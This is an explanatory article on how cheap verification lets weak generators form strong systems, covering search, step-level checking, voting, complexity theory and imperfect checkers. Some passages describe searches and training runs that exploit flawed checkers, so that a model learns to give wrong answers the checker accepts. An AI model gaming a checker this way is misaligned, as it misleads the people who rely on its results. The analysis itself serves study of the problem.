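# Cheap verification as the condition for building superhuman systems from narrow parts

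## What does the claim say, and what counts as cheap verification?

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) gives examples of answers that are quick and slow to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in seconds by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose, but researchers would need years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

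The difference matters in artificial intelligence because some of the strongest AI systems work by trial and error. One part proposes answers, many of them bad, another part tests them, and the system keeps whatever passes. Many attempts can make up for poor proposals if each test takes very little time and effort, but not if it takes years. This leads to the forecast that systems built from modest parts should become superhuman (better than the best human specialists at a task) in games, formal proofs and some kinds of programming well before they do in medicine, business or government.

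### The parts, and where the idea comes from

The generator is the part that proposes candidate answers. It may be a language model, a network that suggests chess moves, or a simple routine that lists every possibility. The checker, called a "verifier" in much of the literature, is the part that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Search means producing many candidates, or extending partial ones, and keeping those the checker accepts or scores highly. A narrow part is a component that is competent at one kind of task but lacks the general ability to set goals and plan across domains. A composite system consists of the generator, the checker, the search procedure and any person who works with them, and it is fairly judged by what they achieve together.

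The human partner may set the goal, choose the problem and decide whether to act on the result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this arrangement a sandwich, in which people define the intent, machines execute it, and people verify the outcome and take responsibility for it. A person who only sets the goal barely slows the system, but one who has to judge every candidate soon becomes its slowest component.

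Early AI researchers called the scheme generate-and-test. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program, looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, where a proof can be checked mechanically because each line must be an axiom, an earlier theorem or a consequence of previous lines under fixed rules. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) report in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that they gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38, about half of those in under a minute each.

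DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford began in 1965, applied the scheme to chemistry. It was designed to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the record of the fragments that remain when an instrument breaks the molecule up. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum described a generator that lists every topologically possible molecule of a given composition exactly once, at first only for molecules without rings. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe the other parts in *DENDRAL*. A planning program narrowed the list in advance. A program named PREDICTOR then computed the spectrum each remaining candidate should produce and rejected candidates whose spectrum did not fit the one from the laboratory. The theory behind those predictions was only partial, so this checker could err. Chemists stayed involved throughout. A demonstration session on a molecule with the formula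 C12H14O ended with 47 structures that met every constraint the user had entered. A chemist in that position can add constraints or, once the list is short enough, rely on judgement.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Two claims are easily confused here, and they need different evidence. The sufficiency claim is that search plus a good checker makes a strong system out of a weak generator. The necessity claim is that nobody can build a strong system from weak parts without cheap verification. Successes in chess or formal proof support sufficiency but not necessity. Testing necessity requires looking for strong systems built from weak parts in tasks where checking is slow or disputed.

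Cheap verification is sufficient only if the generator proposes correct answers often enough. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a fraction of a second. Even with this ideal checker, guessing almost never finds the factors, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difficulty.

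Newell and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same limit. Their main exhaustive alternative to the Logic Theorist would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes. The program had also proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, but it failed when they cleared its memory of previously proved theorems and tried again. When they put one helpful theorem back, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. All three runs used the same rules of inference and differed only in which theorems the generator could use. Lindsay and colleagues similarly credited DENDRAL's performance mainly to its large stock of specific chemical knowledge. So a good checker is enough only if the generator, with whatever guidance it gets, produces a right answer often enough for a search to find one in a practical amount of time.

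Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made an early, strong version of the necessity claim in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). His "Verification Principle" is that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only so far as it can verify that knowledge itself. He was concerned with upkeep, because if people have to find and repair the errors, the system cannot grow beyond what people can monitor and understand.

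A milder version of the claim appears in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, an account of a 2026 talk. Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. The evaluation may come from a checkmate, a valid proof or a successful program run, but it may also come from people, such as users who pick the best of several generated images. If a person's glance counts as a check, the necessity claim is about how much effort checking takes, and no longer about machines that judge themselves. Early commercial use of AI fits this weaker reading. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can verify in seconds.

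The claim that cheap verification is necessary also applies only to systems built from weak parts. A generator that is already excellent needs little checking when it is used, though cheap verification may have been needed to make it excellent.

### Verifier's law

Wei's essay is mainly about how generators become good. According to his "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task, and he calls the two "proportional". He adds a prediction: AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the extent that it has five properties:

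1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, where a bare pass or fail could not.

"Proportional" should be read loosely, since Wei proposes no scale for measuring verifiability. His main evidence is that most benchmarks, or standard test sets, that AI researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This selection effect weakens any attempt to use the law as proof that easy verification is necessary. Researchers have few trusted scores for tasks that are hard to check, so AI may have few recorded successes on them partly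 because its performance has rarely been measured.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list of conditions for a model to be able to practise a task, reproduced in Willison (2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that each attempt can be scored. Wei's list has no separate entry for resetting. Resetting matters little for sudoku but a great deal for tasks in which the model's actions change the outside world.

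Both lists concern training, which uses a checker differently from search at answer time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the result, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker is needed only during training, before anyone uses the model. Search at answer time does not change the model, and it needs a check for the specific problem being solved.

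Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, uses two examples to distinguish verification during training from verification at answer time. A coding task with its own test cases is verifiable as it stands, while a set of competition mathematics problems needs an answer key. The key is enough to train a model, but a new problem comes without one, so a search for its solution has nothing to check candidates against. Wei's best example of cheap verification, Google's AlphaEvolve, belongs to answer-time search, since he describes it as guess-and-check on a single unsolved problem. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) also treats training and answer time as separate stages at which cheap verification can raise performance.

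This matters a lot for the necessity claim, because a model trained on related tasks with cheap checks may still help with a task that has none at answer time. How far skill transfers from checkable to uncheckable tasks is an empirical question that verifier's law does not settle.

### What "cheap" means

Whether verification counts as cheap depends on how much effort it takes to produce a good answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts sudoku, where solving time grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle and checking time only polynomially, with matrix multiplication, where it finds no such shortcut. However, a randomised test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s can check a matrix product faster than any known method computes it, with a small chance of error, so a cheap check may exist before anyone discovers it. The ratio also varies within one kind of task.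 *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits* counted the tool calls that models needed to find answers on the web and to check them. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty. Other tasks are easy to solve and hard to verify, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) notes.

Cheap verification has five distinct dimensions, the first of which is how much money, labour and computing each check takes. Preparation can reduce this amount. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a thorough set of test cases for a program, which take work to create once but then let every later check use almost no further resources.

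Delay is the time until the result is known. Catalini and colleagues include it in their formula for the cost of verification, c = w(S) · t / S, where t is the delay, S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the checker's wage. The delay ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. It raises the cost even when the checker is idle, because someone remains liable for any undiscovered error. Experience shortens the effective wait, since an expert can often foresee the result. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience saves time, verification becomes faster but more expensive. The formula is part of an economic model and is not presented as a measured relation, but it explains why a check that takes an hour of work can still be expensive.

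The number of possible repetitions depends on whether checks can run in parallel and whether the situation can be reset. Human judgement scales poorly even where it is reliable. Catalini and colleagues point out that a manager who can judge one AI agent's output well does not have enough time to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once.

Disagreement about what counts as right limits how accurate a checker can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains a formal version of this claim, in which no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate if some disagreement among people is irreducible. A deterministic checker always returns the same verdict on the same answer, so when competent judges split over an answer, its verdict must contradict some of them. Disagreement also makes training worse, because the reward for the same answer then varies with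 who rated it.

A checker with little random error can still be easy to game. Repeating a check averages out random errors but not a fixed flaw, and a larger search is more likely to find a candidate that exploits the flaw. The danger is greatest when the checker scores a measurable proxy for the quality people want.

Wei's graded reward is not one of the five because it affects how much a system can learn from a check more than the resources the check requires. The entries below are rough estimates of magnitude for the usual check in each case.

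| Task and usual check | Cost per check | Delay | Repetitions | Agreement on what is right | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: result of a finished game | Negligible | None once the game ends | Millions of games | Complete | High for the result, lower for estimates of unfinished positions |
| Lean proof: a program checks every step | Small | Usually seconds to minutes | Very many | Complete on validity, open on whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem | Very high for a given statement |
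| Unit test: a program runs against stated expectations | Small | Milliseconds to minutes | Very many | Complete on pass or fail, partial on which tests to write | Moderate at best |
| Drug: clinical trials | Very high | Years | A handful per compound | Broad, with disputes over how to weigh benefit and harm | Moderate |
| Business strategy: the firm's later results | High | Months to years | Roughly one | Partial | Low |
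| Tax reform: revenue, growth and distribution afterwards | Very high | Years | One per country at a time | Low | Low |

Chess is less simple than its row suggests, because the rules determine who has won but a player needs to know whether a move is good long before the end. Sutton's 2001 essay *Self Verification, The Key to AI* points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not search to the end of the game. The essay describes the program as relying on a position-scoring function that people had tuned and that the program never assessed. This function was an approximate checker, which Deep Blue used because the exact one worked only on finished games.

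Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check each step. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says such a program "cannot be flattered", meaning that a persuasive style does not help a false proof pass. This is why proof scores so high in the last column. Unit tests, small programs that check whether other software behaves as expected, run just as mechanically but are weaker evidence. Keles argues that two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system. Tests check only what somebody chose to specify, so a program can pass all of them and still not do what its users need.

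The tasks in the lower half of the table combine several difficulties. A drug can be tested by a controlled comparison between patients who receive it and patients who do not, but a firm that adopts a strategy cannot run the same years again with a different one. Catalini and colleagues name business strategy as a task where the truth depends on subtle variables that are costly to measure. With tax reform, people also disagree about the aim. Two economists may accept the same figures for revenue and growth but differ over whether the reform succeeded, because one gives more weight to how the burden falls on the poor. Taxpayers also rearrange their affairs to suit the new rules, so what is being tested changes during the test.

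## How does a checker turn weak parts into a strong system?

An ideal checker accepts every correct candidate and rejects every incorrect one. The checkers for finished chess games and Lean proofs come close. Real checkers make mistakes, but we will assume for now that every checker is ideal, because the source and limits of the gain are easiest to see in that case.

### Many tries at one problem

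Call the hit rate π: the probability that a single candidate is correct. One candidate misses with probability 1 − π. If the candidates are independent of each other, all N of them miss with probability (1 − π)^N, so the probability that at least one is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − π)^N

A generator with a hit rate of 1% can reach high coverage, meaning a high chance that at least one candidate is correct, if it produces enough candidates. Its coverage is 63% with 100 candidates, about 95% with 300, and over 99% with 459. As a rule of thumb, the number of candidates needed for 95% coverage is about 3 divided by the hit rate.

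The checker only filters candidates. About three in 300 are correct, and the checker makes it safe to discard the other 297. Without a checker, someone with the same 300 candidates could only pick one at random, and would again be right 1% of the time.

### What a correct answer costs

In practice a system can stop at the first success. Rejection sampling means drawing candidates one after another until the checker accepts one. On average this takes 1/π draws, and the system pays for generating and checking each of them:

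expected cost per solved problem = (generation cost + checking cost) / π

If 1% of candidates are correct and each costs $0.10 to generate, solving a problem takes an average of 100 candidates. With checks at $0.001 each, the total cost is about $10. With checks at $1,000 each, it is about $100,000, and generation accounts for only one ten-thousandth of that. Delays add up in the same way, so a hundred one-month checks that have to run one after another take more than eight years.

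By the same formula, cheap checking favours weak parts in particular. Suppose a better generator is right 10% of the time but costs $5 per candidate. With the $0.001 check, it costs about $50 per solved problem, five times as much as the weak one. With the $1,000 check, it costs about $10,000, a tenth as much as the weak one. So running a poor generator many times can be cheaper when checks are nearly free, but a better generator is worth a much higher price when checks are expensive.

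### Repeated sampling with language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help real models. The models are all weak by today's standards, but the comparison between one attempt and many is still a useful illustration. The researchers drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of theorems to prove in Lean, and a set of competitive programming tasks (CodeContests). On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real faults in software, they stopped at 250 attempts per fault.

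On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt. The relative gain was largest for some of the smallest models. Gemma-2B, with about two billion parameters, went from 0.02% on the programming tasks with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

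These curves rise much more slowly than the formula for a single problem. If every fault in SWE-bench Lite had the same hit rate of 15.9%, 25 attempts would have been enough to fix about 99% of them. But that rate is an average over faults that the model fixes often and faults that it almost never fixes, and extra attempts increasingly go to the second kind. Brown and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the logarithm of coverage is roughly a·N^b, where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. For the smaller of two Llama 3 models on MATH, they fitted a = −1.33 and b = −0.43, which gives a coverage of 83% at 100 samples, close to the 82.9% they measured.

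That figure for MATH assumes an answer key, which a user with a new problem does not have. Brown and colleagues tried three common ways to choose an answer without one: take the most frequent answer, take the answer that a separate model scores highest, or weight the votes by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best of the three selection methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, the generator had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, but these methods failed to select it on more than half of them. Majority voting fails when the correct answer is rare, appearing, for example, in only three of 10,000 samples.

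SWE-bench takes its tests from the changes programmers made when they originally fixed each fault, so the 56% describes a generator paired with a checker that somebody built after solving the problem. A developer with a new fault usually has to write that test first. On MATH, the answer key covers only the final answer, so some successes may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led the smaller Llama model to correct answers on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them sound, but they did not do the same for the much weaker models.

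They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.62% of the faults. One attempt per fault with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24.00%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.70%. These prices exclude the cost of running the tests, which is small in this case. But a weaker model is not always more cost-effective, even when checking is cheap. With the same amount of computing, the small Llama model beat the large one on both sets of word problems and on the Lean theorems, but the large one was almost always ahead on CodeContests. The better choice depends on the ratio of price to hit rate, and on hard programming tasks the small model's hit rate dropped by a larger proportion than its price.

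### Checking every step

The candidates so far were complete answers. Most useful work is a chain of steps, each building on the last, and checkers have a much larger effect on such chains.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a generator gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets the whole chain right with probability 0.9^100, or about once in 37,650 tries. If the checker can check only finished chains, the system generates about 3.8 million steps on average to get one correct chain. If the checker can check each step before the next one begins, the generator can redo any step that fails. Each step then takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 111 step attempts.

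| Steps in the task | Chance that a whole chain is right | Step attempts needed, check at the end only | Step attempts needed, check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 29 | 11 |
| 50 | 1 in 194 | 9,700 | 56 |
| 100 | 1 in 37,650 | 3.8 million | 111 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 280 billion | 222 |

Checking each step limits how much work an error wastes. If a 100-step task is checked only at the end, a mistake at step 60 wastes the work on every other step too. The next attempt must again get all 100 steps right, so their success probabilities multiply. With a check after each step, a mistake wastes only that step and the earlier work is kept, so the attempts needed for each step add up instead. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of L steps takes L/p^L step attempts on average with only a final check, and L/p with a check after each step. The first number grows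 exponentially with the length of the task, while the second grows in proportion to it.

Checking each step also makes very weak parts usable. A generator that gets one step in ten right would complete a 100-step chain once in 10^100 attempts. With a perfect check on each step, it can retry each failed step before moving on, and needs about 1,000 step attempts in total.

All of this depends on how the task is split up. The steps must be small enough for the generator to get right reasonably often, and it must be possible to judge each one from the problem and the earlier steps alone. An accepted step must also leave the task solvable, which is the hardest condition to meet. In chess, a program can tell at once whether a move is legal, but a player can make forty legal moves and lose. Similarly, every line of a Lean proof can follow from the previous ones without bringing the proof closer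 to its goal. The calculation with 111 attempts holds only if the checker can test for progress, but the checks that are easy to run usually test only validity. Without a test for progress, the search has to back up and try other branches, and the number of attempts starts to grow exponentially again.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise in *Verify to Amplify*. They call a generator α-good for a problem if, whenever all the steps so far are correct, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Such a generator may have only an α^L chance of producing a correct chain of L steps. Their system therefore checks each step as it is generated and replaces any that the checker rejects. It gives up on the problem if a step uses up its limit of tries, which is proportional to 1/α and grows only logarithmically with the length of the chain. With α at 10%, 100 steps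 and a perfect checker, a limit of 88 tries per step keeps the risk of giving up on the problem below 1%.

Their definition includes the hard condition, because it requires every correct beginning to have a correct continuation. They acknowledge this and say the definition fits settings where the checker looks for progress as well as logic, as a teacher does when marking homework.

The result also covers a team of narrow generators, which together can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. At each step, at least one generator must have a probability α of continuing correctly, but it can be a different one each time. For example, a problem might need some calculus, then a proof by induction, then a geometric argument. Three specialists that would each fail alone can solve it together if a checker decides whose step to keep. The checker in the paper is a learned one that makes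 mistakes at first, and an expert corrects it during training. The mathematics can't establish how many real tasks divide into steps of the required kind.

### Can voting replace the checker?

Majority voting did badly on MATH, but it did very well in an experiment with a much longer chain of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has no realistic chance of completing it.

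The MAKER system uses separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy for the puzzle, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has appeared k more times than any other. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. With k set to 3, MAKER made all of the million-odd moves without an error.

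If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to a single rival answer (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This works well when p is high. At an error rate of 1% per move, a margin of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of solving the full puzzle without errors, and a margin of four gives a 99% chance. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s·ln s, slightly faster than s itself.

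However, the formula works only if p is above one half or, more generally, if the right answer is the most likely one. Otherwise, extra votes make a wrong answer more likely to win. A perfect checker has no such threshold and can pick out a correct step that turns up once in a hundred tries. With one error per thousand moves, an exact check on each move would have required about 1.05 million calls, while MAKER's margin of three required at least 3.1 million.

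Voting also needs errors to be random, and on the Towers of Hanoi they seem to be. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, and it got none wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that models' declining accuracy on a variant of the puzzle fits a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. But one move in MAKER's full run took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

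*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studies a puzzle where errors are concentrated on a few moves. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the strategy and gave each move to a separate call. The models hardly ever erred on most moves, but once n reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps". More votes did not help, because the model kept choosing the same wrong move. The method broke down beyond n = 11, even though the puzzle with n = 13 has only 195 moves. Voting had carried another model through a million steps, so the length of the task mattered far less than whether the model was usually wrong on any step.

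Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to n = 13 by having it work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes on a move disagreed, and by pooling these forecasts from neighbouring positions. A bad move tends to lead to a contradiction a few moves later, so looking ahead catches some of the errors a checker would catch. They also found that different models make mistakes on different moves, which suggests that mixing models could help.

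*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy" and distinguishes it from sound certification of each step. That distinction seems right, because voting makes a generator that is usually right very reliable but cannot find answers that the generator rarely produces. MAKER also relied on some easy checking. The strategy fixes the correct move in every position, so Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on sample moves beforehand and used them to choose the model and the voting margin. As they make clear, the experiment tests only the execution of a known plan. The same puzzle can be solved with a few lines of ordinary code.

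### Finding and checking in complexity theory

The hope that checking is easier than finding has a precise counterpart in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "can this sudoku be completed?", the certificate is a completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe NP contains much more, but nobody has proved it.

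The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but n variables have 2^n possible settings, which for 100 variables is about 10^30. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Ryan Williams of MIT, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, points out that programs solve SAT all the time in practice, but that nobody knows how to solve the worst case significantly faster than 2^n. OpenAI's claimed disproof of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would not settle P versus NP, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

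The general gap between finding and checking is a well-supported conjecture about worst cases and growth rates. A particular problem in NP may be easy to solve, and a polynomial-time check may still be too slow to run a million times. Some important questions do not seem to belong to NP at all. For example, nobody knows of a short certificate that a chess move is the best one, since it would have to account for every possible reply.

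Universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, is an extreme theoretical case of a weak generator with a good checker. It uses no knowledge of the problem. It runs all possible programs side by side and passes their outputs to the checker until a correct answer appears. A program that is l bits long gets roughly 2^−l of the computing time. If some program of that length solves the problem in t operations, universal search solves it in about 2^l·t operations, plus the time for checking.

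The factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem, so Levin's search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. But that constant is far too large for practical use. For a program of only 100 bytes, or 800 bits, it is about 10^241. It corresponds to the 1/π in the cost formula, since 2^−l is the chance of producing the right program by tossing coins. On this view, a trained generator is useful because it gives good candidates far more probability than coin tosses would.

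### Where a perfect checker does not help

Factoring, the earlier example of a problem whose answer is easy to check but hard to find, shows the same limit. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, relies on 617-digit products of two primes. There are about 10^305 primes of the right size, so a search that guesses among them will never finish.

Mathematicians have factoring methods that are enormously better than guessing but still far too slow. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that factoring takes about 2^80 operations for a 1,024-bit key and 2^112 for a 2,048-bit key. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) puts the smaller figure at 500,000 to 1,000,000 years of work for one processor core. The larger key takes about four billion times as much work.

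In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (路老闆, 2026) reports that no government, company or research team had announced a break, and that the Anthropic paper that fed the discussion concerns a different kind of cryptography. The US National Security Agency did announce on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some current encryption systems, but it did not name them. Checking proposed factors has been exact and has taken almost no computation since RSA appeared in the 1970s, but in half a century this has not made the factors any easier to find. If someone one day factors such numbers quickly, it will be because of a better way to generate the factors.

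A checker can only pick out a correct answer if the model produces one, and some of the models in *Large Language Monkeys* never did on the CodeContests programming tasks. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 samples. A success rate of 0.03% per sample on any one problem would have given a 95% chance of solving it at least once. With the same procedure and tests, Gemma-2B reached 7.1%. Repeated sampling did help Pythia on MATH, where one of the smallest models went from 0.27% to 57%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right program, but that doesn't mean it will do so within a practical number of samples.

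A checker can turn weak parts into a strong system only if the parts produce right answers often enough. The same condition applies to training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that never succeeds gets no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

A graded signal can make up for a negligible chance of guessing the whole answer. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million settings, but if each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 60 tries. Checking every step of a chain gives the same kind of signal, and so does a score that rises as a candidate improves, as long as the score leads towards a correct answer. Guessing factors gives no such signal, because two wrong factors can multiply to a number very close to the target and still be nowhere near the right pair.

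Factoring software can be improved step by step, because a timer shows whether a change has made it faster and by how much. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a 260-digit challenge number in September 2026, using AI agents to help write and tune the code. The method was the long-known number field sieve, and by Lu's account the work on the code cut the cost of its most expensive stage about tenfold. The computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth about $414,000.

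## How reliable must the checker be?

Real checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. The true-accept rate T is the probability that a checker accepts a correct answer, and the false-accept rate F is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An ideal checker has T = 1 and F = 0.

With a hit rate of π, a candidate is correct and passes with probability Tπ, and it is wrong and passes with probability F(1 − π). The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

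accuracy of accepted answers = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

Suppose a checker accepts every correct candidate and one wrong candidate in a thousand (T = 1, F = 0.1%). If the hit rate is 1%, then 100,000 candidates include 1,000 correct ones. The checker accepts all of these and about 99 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem with a hit rate of 0.01%, the same number of candidates includes only 10 correct ones, and the same checker accepts them along with about 100 wrong ones. Only 9% of the accepted answers are then right. Testing for rare diseases has the same problem, since even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

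The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds that a fresh candidate is right, multiplied by T/F. This checker multiplies the odds by 1,000, whatever the problem. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, F can be at most about 0.01% when the hit rate is 1%, and about 0.0001% when the hit rate is 0.01%. So if the hit rate is a hundred times lower, F must be about a hundred times lower too. More computing power can produce more candidates, but it doesn't make a fixed checker more reliable.

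Rejecting correct answers is often a less serious mistake than accepting wrong ones. If F is zero, a checker that rejects half of the correct candidates only doubles the number of candidates needed. But when F is above zero, halving T lowers the accuracy of accepted answers as much as doubling F does.

Searching for longer does not get around the limit. On the harder problem, the generator needs 10,000 candidates on average to produce a correct one, but the checker accepts something after about 909, and it is usually wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a system that draws N candidates and submits a random one of those accepted:

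chance of success = accuracy of accepted answers × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that the checker accepts a candidate, right or wrong. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the first factor is the upper limit on the chance of success. This limit has little effect when there are few candidates. At a hit rate of 1%, ten candidates give a 9.5% chance of success with this checker and 9.6% with an ideal one. With a thousand candidates, the chances are 91% and almost 100%. A small trial can therefore fail to reveal that a checker is flawed.

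### How strict should the checker be?

Many checkers return a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to pass. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but also rejects more correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting T against F for every possible threshold. Everything passes at the top right corner of the plot, and almost nothing passes near the bottom left. A checker that scores at random produces a straight diagonal line between these two corners.

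The checker's best threshold depends on how many attempts the system has. Iyengar examined AI agents that fixed real software bugs while a language model scored their patches. With a single attempt, discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the correct patches that the checker rejected. The paper's planning method used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

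With ever more attempts, a system can afford to be ever stricter, which means moving along the curve towards the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out where this leads. Let r be the slope of the curve at the origin, which is the ratio of T to F for the answers with the very highest scores. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches

limit at high compute = rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

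This is the earlier formula with T/F replaced by r. If the hit rate is 10%, a slope of 20 gives a limit of 69%, and a slope of 200 gives 96%. The limit disappears only if the checker, at its strictest setting, still accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones. The same limit applies to best-of-N, which draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling does at least as well for the same average number of candidates if a higher score always means a higher chance of being right.

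At small budgets the checker is only slightly strict, so it just has to throw out the worst answers. As the budget grows and the checker gets stricter, it has to tell correct answers from the most convincing wrong ones. A checker can be good at the first task and bad at the second, so success at small budgets does not predict success at large ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in general, the results up to any given budget are compatible both with accuracy eventually falling to zero and with it rising to 100%. If answers with higher scores are always more likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stop improving immediately or rise to 100%.

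Their experiments show the effect on a modest scale. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered the word problems in GSM8K, and two larger models from the same family scored its answers. The two checkers performed equally well at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

Measuring the checker directly can improve the forecast. Iyengar estimated T and F from a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. In simulations with 32 such answers per problem, forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. With real program tests, the advantage shrank to about half a percentage point. The power law did better when the system returned the highest-scored answer. That fits the theory, because the outcome then depends on the few highest scores, and a small sample contains hardly any of them.

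The limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best trained model produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling with the same checker. Training against a flawed checker would then teach the model to give wrong answers that the checker accepts, along with correct ones.

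### Can a weak generator catch up with a strong one?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether repeated attempts let weak models match strong ones when the checker is imperfect. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with a few tests each. These original tests served as the checker, and the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, determined whether a program was really correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

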